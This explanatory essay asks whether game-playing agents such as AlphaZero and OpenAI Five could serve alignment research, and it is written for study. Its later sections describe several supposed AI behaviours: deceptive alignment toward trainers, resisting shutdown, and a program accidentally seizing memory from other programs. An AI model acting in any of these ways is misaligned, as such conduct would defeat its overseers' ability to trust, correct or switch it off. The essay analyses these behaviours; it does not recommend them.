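# AlphaGo, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar as possible testbeds for AI alignment research

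## The four systems and what it takes to study one

AlphaGo, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are game-playing AI systems that DeepMind and OpenAI presented between 2016 and 2019. All four learned at least partly by trial and error and reached or passed the level of top human players. They also looked like the most goal-directed AI systems of their time, in the sense of choosing actions for their expected outcomes, though researchers disagree about how well the term fits a game program.

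AlphaGo, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were possible testbeds for AI alignment, the field concerned with AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. A useful testbed is a system that bears on an alignment question and that researchers can access well enough to run experiments. Access was a serious obstacle here because the companies kept the trained networks private and training was expensive. Which alignment questions could researchers have studied with these agents, who had the access to do so, and did secrecy and cost prevent them from finding answers?

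### The systems

AlphaGo plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, by DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2016), reports that in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the top player of the previous decade, by four games to one. *Learning to Play*, a textbook by Plaat (2026), reports that specialists had thought such a win was at least ten years away. DeepMind is a London subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

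DeepMind followed with AlphaZero in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind applied this single learning method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate copy for each. AlphaZero played against other programs, since the best chess programs had been stronger than any human for years. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses, and AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind Go program, with 60 wins and 40 losses.

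OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained it from June 2018 to April 2019, and on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) described OpenAI, which owned the system, as a non-profit "recently turned for-profit".

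AlphaStar is DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. In January 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported 5–0 wins over two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, though MaNa then beat a newer prototype in a live exhibition. By October, a later version had reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, and DeepMind ranked it above 99.8% of active players. This is weaker evidence of skill than a win over a reigning champion.

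### How such a system learns

All four systems used reinforcement learning. Tic-tac-toe shows how it works. The agent, which is the program that learns, looks at the board and picks a move. At the end of the game it receives a reward, a number its designers fixed in advance, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Nobody tells the agent which moves were good, so it has to learn over many games which ones tend to bring reward.

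Suppose the agent keeps a table with one number for each position it can leave on the board. The number is its estimate of the chance of winning from there, and every entry starts at 0.5. After each of its moves the agent shifts the number for the previous position a little towards the number for the new one:

V(previous) ← V(previous) + α × [V(new) − V(previous)]

Here V is the estimate, or value, of a position, and α is a small fraction, such as 0.1, that sets the speed of learning. If the new move completes a row of three, the new position is worth 1, and the value of the previous position rises from 0.5 to 0.55. In a later game, the value of the position one step earlier rises from 0.5 to 0.505. After enough games, the effect of a win spreads back to the opening moves. A second table can hold the agent's policy, which gives each legal move in each position a probability. On the empty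 board, all nine squares might start at one in nine, and learning raises the probability of moves that led to wins.

Tables work for tic-tac-toe because the game is tiny. Its nine squares, each blank, X or O, allow at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. The same count for the 361 points of a Go board gives 3^361, or roughly 10^172, which is too many entries for any table. Designers therefore replace the tables with neural networks, which can compute an answer even for positions that never came up in training. A policy network gives each possible action a probability, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo used networks of both kinds to select moves and evaluate positions (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*), while AlphaZero used one network with both outputs. Both programs also ran Monte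 Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that uses the networks to guide its exploration of future moves. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no such procedure and acted directly on their networks' outputs.

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI Five had about 159 million of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the system and inspect it, but the published paper alone explains how the system was trained without providing an agent to experiment on.

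The learner also needs opponents, and a program that is already better than most people will soon run out of human ones. In self-play, the agent learns from games against current or past copies of itself. In tic-tac-toe, it would play both X and O, and each side would face a harder opponent as the other improved. An agent that plays only its newest version can forget how to beat older ones, which is why past copies are included. DeepMind compares this forgetting to a rock-paper-scissors player who moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting any better. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%. AlphaZero began self-play with random moves, but AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games.

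### Two questions about alignment

One alignment question is whether the objective designers give a system is the one they want. If the tic-tac-toe agent got a small reward for every pair it lined up, it might learn to collect pairs and miss wins. OpenAI Five shows how ordinary it is for the two objectives to differ. Berner and colleagues wanted a policy that would beat professionals, but they trained it on a reward that also counted things like gathering resources and characters dying, and they found these extra signals important for successful training. The resulting policy beat the world champions, but the reward was still a substitute that the team had put together from its own knowledge of the game.

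The other question is whether the trained system pursues the intended objective in new situations. Even a perfect reward does not guarantee this, because training keeps whatever weights earn reward in the training games, and several different goals may earn it equally well there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) carefully defines the problem as a system competently pursuing an undesired goal that does well in training but badly in novel test situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates it with a simple video game. The agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin, so the reward is correct. But in training, reaching the coin nearly always coincides with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to go to the end of the level. When the two no longer coincide, it still goes to the end of the level instead of the coin.

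The word "competently" makes this hard to test, because a system can also fail in a new situation by not knowing what to do there, which is a different fault with a different remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world responds to its actions and another of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should make the agent less clumsy, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement may do harm by helping the agent plan more skilfully towards the wrong goal. A lost game of Go or Dota 2 is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about an agent's goals. To find a misplaced goal, an experimenter would have to show that the agent was competently pursuing something other than winning.

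### Four levels of access

How far an experimenter can get with either question depends on their access to the system. For game agents, it helps to distinguish between playing against a system, querying its network, having its weights, and being able to retrain it.

Anyone who can play against an agent can test whether it is exploitable, that is, whether some unusual style of play beats it reliably. OpenAI ran this test by letting anyone challenge OpenAI Five online for four days in April 2019. In total, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games, so at least one team won more than once. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of all games, and 99% when the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned are excluded. Playing against an agent can reveal a weakness but does little to explain it, and players see only the positions that their games happen to reach.

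That last limit does not apply to a researcher who can query the network. The researcher can submit any position, including one that no sensible game would produce, and read the move probabilities and the estimated chance of winning. A program can then attack the network by altering a position, submitting it again, and keeping the changes that most increase the network's error. It can repeat this far more often than a human could play. However, failing to find an error this way is weak evidence that none exists. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which discusses general AI models, warns that methods limited to inputs and outputs have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

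With the weights, researchers can study what a network computes internally, which is called interpretability. They can run a private copy, record its activations (the intermediate numbers it produces on the way to a move), and train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from them, such as the move the agent will make two turns later. They can also change an activation and see whether the move changes. This bears on the second alignment question more directly than records of play do, because two networks might choose the same move in every recorded game but compute it differently.

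Retraining lets an experimenter test where a behaviour came from. For example, retraining the coin-collecting agent with the coin in different places would show whether it still ran to the end of the level. Changes to the reward or the choice of opponents can be tested the same way. Unlike the other levels, this one is open to outsiders who have neither the original weights nor the owner's permission. They can train a new agent from a published method if they have the skill and computing power.

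Auditors of today's general AI models use a similar scale. The one in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) runs from black-box access (queries only) through grey-box access (a partial view of the internals) to white-box access (which includes the weights). It puts training data, source code and custom fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in a separate class. Access beyond querying is mostly limited to insiders, and *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that developers decide what outsiders get. Likewise, staff at DeepMind and OpenAI could study the game agents at every level, while outsiders could mostly just play, often only by invitation. After AlphaGo's last game against Lee, one commentator looked forward to using it as a study tool "when it's available for us to play at home".

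### The price of retraining

The usual measure of a training run is the petaflop/s-day, which OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) defines as 10^15 neural-network operations per second, kept up for one day. An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the unit comes to 8.64 × 10^19 operations, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. OpenAI Five took 770 petaflop/s-days, give or take 50:

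770 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 operations

AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, which OpenAI estimates at about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days of compute. OpenAI Five used roughly 130,000 times as much. OpenAI judged in 2018 that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, although one run's share of that price was much lower.

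Costs like these limited experiments even at OpenAI, which had full access to its own system. Dota 2 and the team's code changed about every two weeks on average, and Berner and colleagues write that training a new agent each time would have taken too much time and money. Instead, they built tools to transfer the old weights into a modified network. They also say that the expense of each experiment made it impractical to investigate every detail of the policy and the training system.

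The cost has since fallen, at least for Go. Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, says in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that work that once took a research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing power.

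## Whether the game agents had goals, and which alignment questions they could answer

Some alignment questions apply only to systems that pursue goals. Whether the game agents could help answer them depends on whether "trying to win" literally describes AlphaZero or OpenAI Five, or is just a convenient way to talk about a program that turns positions into moves.

### The case for goals

AlphaZero is the easiest of these agents to describe as having a goal. Its tree search tried out sequences of moves and replies from the current position, estimated where they led, and explored mostly the moves with the best estimated chance of winning. It had one objective, and when the opponent did something unexpected, it searched again from the new position. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no search procedure, but a match of Dota 2 or StarCraft II takes thousands of decisions, and an early investment may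 not bring an advantage until much later. Most other AI systems of the period did nothing comparable. An image classifier, for example, only labelled pictures.

The way the agents learned supports the same conclusion. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, argues that goal-directed agency will not arise unless training selects for it, and that a complex, competitive environment would select for it especially strongly. Agents in such an environment have to adapt their plans to their opponents, and they benefit from considering more plans, over a longer period, than their rivals do. Self-play in StarCraft II provides this kind of environment on a small scale.

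A system's behaviour in new situations is also evidence of whether it has goals. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One uses the rules to search through possible continuations, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. Shah considers a system goal-directed if observers can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal.

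AlphaZero would probably fall between the two programs. Suppose someone reversed the rules of Go, so that the smaller territory wins, and gave the new rules to the search without retraining the network. The search would score finished games correctly, but from an opening position it rarely reaches the end of a game, so it relies on the network's estimate of the chance of winning, which would still favour the larger territory. AlphaZero would therefore play for the wrong result until its search could reach the end of the game. OpenAI Five has no component that could be given new rules, so it would play as before. Shah makes the related point that anyone who knows OpenAI Five learned by self-play can predict that it will cope badly with tactics missing from its training games, such as standing still to turn invisible. Someone who assumed only that it was trying to win would not have predicted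 this.

### Competence without comprehension

Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective, which is what its makers or its training select it to do well at, from any goal the system itself has. Insects sustain complex societies through instinct without understanding what the instincts are for, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "competence without comprehension". Ngo applies this description to image classifiers and "(probably)" to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. In this view, the two agents can be good at winning without understanding what winning is or how their actions bring it about. The "probably" is needed because Ngo offers no evidence from inside either network.

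For a system to have goals of its own, Ngo proposes six abilities, each a matter of degree, as a starting point for analysis. Ngo does not grade the game agents on them, but the designs of the agents settle several of the entries:

| Ability | AlphaZero with its search | OpenAI Five and AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | Its moves appear in the search tree, but the program and its computer do not | Their observations cover only the game |
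| Planning: considering many sequences of behaviour, including long ones | Yes, through the hand-written search | Unknown without a look inside the network |
| Consequentialism: choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | Yes, by estimated chance of winning | Training rewarded outcomes, but the networks may not compare them |
| Scale: sensitivity to effects over long distances and times | To the end of one game | To the end of one match |
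| Coherence: internal unity behind the plan it judges best | High, with one search and one score | Unknown, since a network could contain competing habits |
| Flexibility: adapting plans as circumstances change | High in familiar kinds of position | High in familiar kinds of match |

AlphaZero does well on planning and consequentialism because its programmers wrote both into the search. It does badly on self-awareness and scale, which matter a great deal for safety. Ngo is mainly concerned about systems that gather power as a means to other ends. A system will do that only if its goals are large enough for power to help, and AlphaZero's objective does not extend beyond the game.

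The important entries for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are unknown, and the agents' design may not settle them. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020) borrows a distinction from psychology between goal-directed behaviour, which depends on its consequences, and habits, which a stimulus triggers more or less automatically. AlphaZero plans with a model of its world, the rules of the game. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned without one, so by this analogy their behaviour would be habitual. Ngo distrusts inferences of this kind and predicts that a generally intelligent AI would end up planning with an implicit model even if its designers had not provided one.

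### Where the optimizer sits

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training searches through possible weights, but the resulting network may only apply rules of thumb. If the network does its own search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. Ngo finds this definition a promising start but doubts that "explicitly represents" has a clear meaning, even for a human brain.

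AlphaZero certainly contains an optimizer, but programmers wrote it. Whether its network contains another is an open question, and Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when to expect one. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of search in each situation, and the rest on tuning rules of thumb. The tuning spreads over all N situations, while the search applies in full to whichever one comes up. Training then favours the amount of search x* that makes the total per situation largest:

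x* = arg max over x of [(P − f(x)) / N + x]

With made-up values of P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x², the best x is 1 when N = 20, and only 1 of the 50.5 bits available per situation comes from search. When N = 200, the best x is 10. Building the search then uses all of P, but it supplies 10 bits per situation, compared with 5 from tuning alone. Learning to search is therefore more useful in more varied environments.

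Go and chess are extremely varied, and Hubinger and colleagues think a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search to play chess well. AlphaZero had built-in search, which they argue reduces the benefit of learning another search process. By that reasoning, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which had no built-in search, are better candidates for mesa-optimizers. Both also kept a memory from one moment to the next, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to make complex internal computation easier.

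Both steps are doubtful. The toy model exaggerates the advantage of search in Go, because shapes and tactics recur and one rule of thumb can work in many positions. Also, AlphaZero's network learns to imitate the tree search's move choices. Any internal look-ahead that helps it predict those choices would improve its performance in training, so the hand-written search might encourage the network to learn its own.

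### The 2019 exchange about AlphaZero's network

Hubinger and colleagues also posted their chapter "Conditions for Mesa-Optimization" on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. In the comments, a reader and a co-author disagreed about how much search happens within AlphaZero's network itself. The reader expected AlphaZero to remain very good without its tree search, and to keep improving even without it if DeepMind used a larger network and more computing power. The co-author believed that the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, the chess title below Grandmaster, which is very good but not superhuman. The co-author suspected that the network did some search and would have to do more to match the full program.

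The reader rejected that last step, arguing that a large enough collection of rules of thumb could reach any level of play, so even if the existing network did contain something like a tree search, a larger network trained the same way might no longer need it. Another participant replied with an invented game. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text, and after each turn a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a code that is practically impossible to predict without computing it. After ten turns, the first player wins if the hash begins with a 1. Rules of thumb seem useless here, but a program can play perfectly by checking all 2^10 = 1,024 sequences of moves. The reader agreed and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of "realistic".

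AlphaZero's search works well because the rules of a board game give it a perfect simulator. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar succeeded at Dota 2 and StarCraft II without this kind of search. Their success suggested that training could replace most of the search during play, though their networks were hard to interpret and might have been searching internally without anyone noticing.

Nobody in this discussion had measurements to settle the question, which required access to a network's weights. Researchers later found evidence of look-ahead in open chess and Go networks, but finding search inside a network would not, on its own, identify a goal. As the reader noted in 2019, a system may have broad abilities without dividing neatly into an objective and the capabilities that serve it, much as people do many things that look like changing their objectives.

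### What coherence arguments add

Some arguments for goal-directedness don't rely on experiments. According to coherence arguments, an agent should act as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome. Otherwise, some other strategy would never do worse than the agent's and would sometimes do better. For example, suppose someone pays a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. They end up with a banana again and three fewer pennies. A very capable agent would avoid such losses, and some people conclude from this that it must have goals.

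In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah objects that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. If a utility function assigns 1 to the exact history an agent produces and 0 to every other history, the agent maximizes it perfectly. This is true even of a robot that only twitches or a Go program that resigns on its first move. Describing AlphaZero as a utility maximizer therefore doesn't help predict whether it would pursue a win under unfamiliar conditions.

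*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's logic but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. As its title indicates, it claims that there is a pressure towards goals, which is weaker than proving that every coherent agent has them. *there are no coherence theorems* disputes the starting point of the debate, arguing that no theorem establishes that agents must act like expected-utility maximizers or risk following a dominated strategy.

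Shah's objection seems right as far as it goes, but reward also pushes game agents towards having goals. It depends on outcomes, so training keeps networks that bring those outcomes about. However, an engineer also selects a bottle cap for its results, and the cap doesn't represent any outcome, so this pressure doesn't show that a network represents the outcome it produces.

### Why a game agent might resemble later systems

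An agent with very limited goals could still be worth studying if more dangerous systems will share its design. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects a future "brain-like" AI that learns by reinforcement and plans with a learned model of the world. Byrnes thinks its safety profile will be more like MuZero's than a language model's, though not exactly like either. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of a game instead of receiving the rules.

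Byrnes attributes a language model's skilful answers almost entirely to imitation of what people would write in similar circumstances, and its kind behaviour comes from the same imitation. A brain-like AI would choose actions because they were part of plans that past rewards had made attractive, not because it was imitating people. Programmers would write the reward function, and the code would shape the system's desires even if it did not match what they meant. The system would also judge its plans with a learned value function, which approximates the reward in familiar situations but diverges from it in new ones. If the rules of its game were reversed, AlphaZero would show the same mismatch on a small scale, because its search would use the correct win condition while its network still estimated values under the old rules.

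Byrnes's future AI would also differ greatly from AlphaZero. It would keep learning while it worked, whereas AlphaZero's weights stay fixed after training. Byrnes also considers current reinforcement learning good in certain settings, such as chess, and poor in many others. The forecast of a new kind of AI may be wrong, but the comparison does not depend on it entirely, because Byrnes also expects language models to become more prone to scheming if more of their abilities come from reinforcement learning.

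### Questions the agents could bear on

Four alignment questions look suitable for experiments on agents like these, even if their goals were rudimentary.

- Does a network learn to plan when training rewards only results? Games suit this question because a researcher can compare what a network computes now with the moves it makes later. AlphaZero's network without the tree search is one candidate, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are others. The experiment requires the weights.
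- How badly can a system fail if it is excellent on average? A game has a clear result, and an attacking program can play a huge number of games in search of a reliable way to win. Researchers later attacked the open Go engine KataGo like this. Playing or querying an agent is enough to find such a failure.
- What happens when a shaped reward, one with extra signals added to guide learning, stands in for the true aim? In most real tasks nobody can measure the true aim exactly, but in Dota 2 it is simply to win. A researcher could train agents on different versions of OpenAI Five's reward, count their wins separately, and set up matches in which gathering resources conflicts with winning. Testing an existing agent this way requires control over the game, and finding out which part of the reward caused the behaviour requires retraining.
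- Can people understand and check choices that are better than their own? A Go professional who studies AlphaZero's moves has the same problem as a future overseer of superhuman AI, but with a way to check the answers, since more search and further games can usually show whether a move was good. That makes it possible to test whether an explanation improves people's judgement or merely their confidence. Queries would do for a first experiment, while explanations drawn from a network's internals need the weights.

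### Questions they could hardly touch

The agents offer little help with specifying human values. The rules of Go define a win, so nobody had to work out what people care about to train AlphaZero. Byrnes describes a future AI's source code as having an empty space labelled "reward function", and claims that nobody knows what to put there. A researcher could make a game more like that problem by hiding the win condition and having the agent learn it from people's judgements of positions. This would be a good test of a method for conveying an objective, because the researcher could compare the result with the real rules. It would not help with objectives that people cannot state or do not agree on.

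The game agents are also mostly unsuitable for studying deception of overseers. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a network models its training objective and optimizes for it only as a means to some other end. Such a network would need some representation of its own training, but AlphaStar's observations contained a map and units and no information about its training.

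Games involve plenty of deception, but it is aimed at opponents. StarCraft II hides part of the map, so an agent can gain by feinting at one base and attacking another. Researchers could use feints to test whether a probe of the agent's network detects an attack that its visible behaviour conceals, and the technique might carry over to other systems. They couldn't use feints to study how agents deceive their trainers, because the reward comes from the game program, which records a win regardless of what anyone believes. The agent therefore gains nothing by misleading the people who train it.

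Resistance to shutdown raises a similar problem. The standard argument, which Shah sums up with the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", is that an agent will stop people from turning it off because it could not achieve its goal afterwards. AlphaZero can only make moves on a board, and nothing in its input represents the computer it runs on. A researcher could add an off switch to the game itself, such as a square that makes AlphaZero lose if the opponent reaches it. AlphaZero would then defend the square, but only because the new rules count its capture as a loss. An agent like OpenAI Five could learn to guard a switch over many matches. That would be a trained response, whereas the worry is about an agent that works out the value of staying on without any practice.

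A chess program might also learn to take computing resources from other programs without representing those programs at all. Suppose its tree search has no memory limit. If the search fills the memory, the operating system may close other programs to free some, and the search can then examine more positions and play better. If the network controlled how widely the search spread, training might reinforce this behaviour. This depends on an engineering mistake that a simple memory limit would prevent. It could still teach researchers something about how systems acquire resources by accident, but a test of resistance to shutdown needs an agent that can represent being switched off and affect whether that happens.

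## AlphaGo and AlphaZero, studied mainly inside DeepMind

DeepMind's researchers, who had full access to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, published three studies between 2020 and 2025 that bear on robustness, planning and human understanding, though none was intended as alignment research. AlphaGo also failed once in public, in the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol. The failure and the studies are easier to follow with some knowledge of the tree search, which determines which moves the program examines and produces the answers that the network learns to imitate.

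### How the search picks a move

On each turn, AlphaZero runs simulations to build a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. A simulation consists of selection, evaluation and backup. During training, Silver and colleagues ran 800 simulations for every move.

In selection, the program walks down the tree and takes the move with the highest score at every position on the way. Silver and colleagues describe the score in words: it favours moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the policy output and a high average value. A common way to write it is:

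score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the simulations through the move, and P is the probability the network gives that move. The search has visited the move n times and the position before it N times. The constant c sets how strongly the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the current position has had 100 visits. Move A has an average value of 0.55, a probability of 0.6 and 60 visits. Move B has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and 10 visits. Other moves account for the remaining 30.

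A: 0.55 + 0.6 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.65

B: 0.50 + 0.3 × 10 / 11 ≈ 0.77

The program follows B because it has hardly visited B, even though A has the better average and twice the probability. If B's average stays at 0.50, B keeps the higher score for ten more visits, and then the search returns to A.

The network evaluates the new position at the end of the line. Its probability for each legal move becomes that move's P, and its value output estimates the final result. If the game is already over, the program uses the actual result instead.

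Backup includes this estimate in the average of every move up the line, switching the sign or side at alternate moves because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the position under B gets an estimate of 0.80, B's average rises from 0.50 to (10 × 0.50 + 0.80) / 11 ≈ 0.53, and its visits rise from 10 to 11. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. A move's average can be high by luck after one or two visits, but a move usually gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high.

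In DeepMind's tests, Stockfish, an older kind of chess engine, examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 80,000. Stockfish also chooses its move by working back from the best result each side can force, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. AlphaZero averages its network's evaluations, and Silver and colleagues argue that this lets the errors cancel out over a large part of the tree. But a network that misjudges every position of a certain kind in the same way will still mislead the search, because those errors don't cancel.

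### How the network learns from the search

AlphaZero generates its training data by playing itself with the search switched on. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and the final result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

The network outputs v, its estimate of the result, and p, its move probabilities. The first term shrinks as the estimate approaches the actual result, and the middle term shrinks as the probabilities approach the visit shares. The last term penalizes large weights.

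Suppose that after 800 simulations move B has 560 visits, A has 200 and the other moves have 40 in total. The visit shares are 70% for B, 25% for A and 5% for the rest, whereas the network had given them 30%, 60% and 10%. If we treat the other moves as one, the middle term of the loss is about 1.09, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network matched the visit shares. After the network trains on these shares, the search will start with B as the favourite in similar positions and can use its visits to look for an even better move.

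The Modern Descartes blog essay *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) describes the core of the method as a loop in which search uses computing time to produce better assessments, the network learns from them, and the improved network makes the next search better. One risk is that a move with a very low probability gets few visits, so its probability stays low. Silver and colleagues counter this by mixing random noise into the probabilities at the root of the search tree during self-play.

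### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved through self-play. A separate network estimated the chance of winning. To evaluate a position, the program combined that estimate with the result of a fast, rough game played out to the end.

DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It used no human games or rough playouts, and a single network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of the result. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee.

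AlphaZero followed two months later and removed most of what was specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of the position, so AlphaGo Zero trained on eight versions of each position. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, and AlphaZero trained without the extra versions in chess, shogi and Go. It also estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws. AlphaZero always generated its self-play games with the latest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero had used its best network so far and replaced it only when a newer one beat it by a set margin.

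Silver and colleagues trained each copy of AlphaZero for 700,000 steps. They used 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, to play the games and another 64 to adjust the weights. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, and the chess program overtook Stockfish after about four hours. The version of AlphaGo Zero that AlphaZero beat had trained for three days. DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer, but Silver and colleagues did not repeat that longer training.

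### What a training run cost

DeepMind did not publish a price for these runs. A widely read outside estimate, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), works backwards from the AlphaGo Zero paper, which reports 4.9 million self-play games in 72 hours and about 0.4 seconds per move on a machine with four TPUs. The essay assumes 211 moves per game:

4.9 million × 211 × 0.4 seconds ≈ 414 million machine-seconds

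The 72-hour run lasted 259,200 seconds, so it needed about 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs. At Google's March 2018 rental price of $6.50 per TPU per hour, the run would have cost $2,986,822.

AlphaGo Zero also had a longer run of about 40 days and 29 million games. The network in that run had twice as many layers, so the essay doubles the time per move and estimates a cost of $35,354,222. The estimate is a product of its assumptions, so changing any one of them changes the total proportionally. If the larger network took only one and a half times as long per move, the total would fall to about $26.5 million.

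In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated the cost of the computation in the final training runs of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. It based the estimates on the amount of computation in each run and on data about the price and performance of graphics processors. The cost grew roughly threefold a year. Epoch AI warns that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates.

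The two methods can give very different answers for the same run. The rental price probably includes a substantial profit for Google, as the 2018 essay acknowledges, and a rented chip costs the same whether it is calculating or waiting for data. Pricing the operations by the cost of hardware leaves out the profit, but it relies on an estimate of the computation and on graphics-card prices, although AlphaGo Zero played its games on TPUs. In 2018 OpenAI judged that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, which also suggests that $35 million was well above DeepMind's own cost. But the rental price was the relevant one for an outsider who wanted to repeat the experiment that year.

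The chess version of AlphaZero was much cheaper to train. At the same hourly price, 5,000 TPUs for 9 hours would cost about $290,000, and the Go version about $1.1 million. The figures are rough because the chips were an older generation, but these were still large sums for an academic group, especially since an experiment on the effects of training usually needs several runs. Open reimplementations later brought the cost down.

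### What DeepMind released

DeepMind's papers describe the method in enough detail for others to rebuild it, and the AlphaZero preprint includes ten complete games against Stockfish. In December 2017 DeepMind also released AlphaGo Teach, an online tool that showed AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning for thousands of common opening sequences. Players could browse these estimates but could not query AlphaGo about positions of their own.

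The weights and code stayed private. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) wrote that sharing them "would be technically infeasible at present". In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead explained that the codebase and games were proprietary.

Size cannot have been a technical obstacle to sharing the network. The one McGrath and colleagues describe has 20 blocks, each with two layers of 256 filters that cover 3-by-3 areas of the board. That makes 20 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256, or about 24 million weights, which would fit in a file of roughly 100 megabytes. The code may have depended on Google's internal systems, but other programmers could have written new code to run the weights.

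McGrath and colleagues put opening-move data and a visual breakdown of AlphaZero's activations online, and Schut and colleagues published all the chess puzzles from their experiment with grandmasters. Outsiders can use this material to check parts of the analysis, but they cannot test a new idea on the same network.

### Game four against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo had won the first three games against Lee before they played the fourth on 13 March 2016. At move 78, Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. AlphaGo's network had given that move a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo answered badly. Hassabis posted during the game that the value network's output was still around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then made several moves that looked like a beginner's, and later resigned.

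The selection rule suggests how the search could miss such a move. If a move has a probability of 0.0001 and c is 1, its exploration bonus is only 0.01 when the position has had 10,000 visits and the move itself has had none. The search will spend nearly all its time on other replies. AlphaGo's exact rule and settings differed from this example, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

The strange moves that followed also have a plausible explanation. AlphaGo was trained to win and had no reward for losing by less. Once every sensible move has a very low estimated chance of winning, a move that works only if the opponent blunders can have a slightly higher estimate. To a spectator, the program seems to have stopped trying to win, even if it is still choosing the move with the highest estimate.

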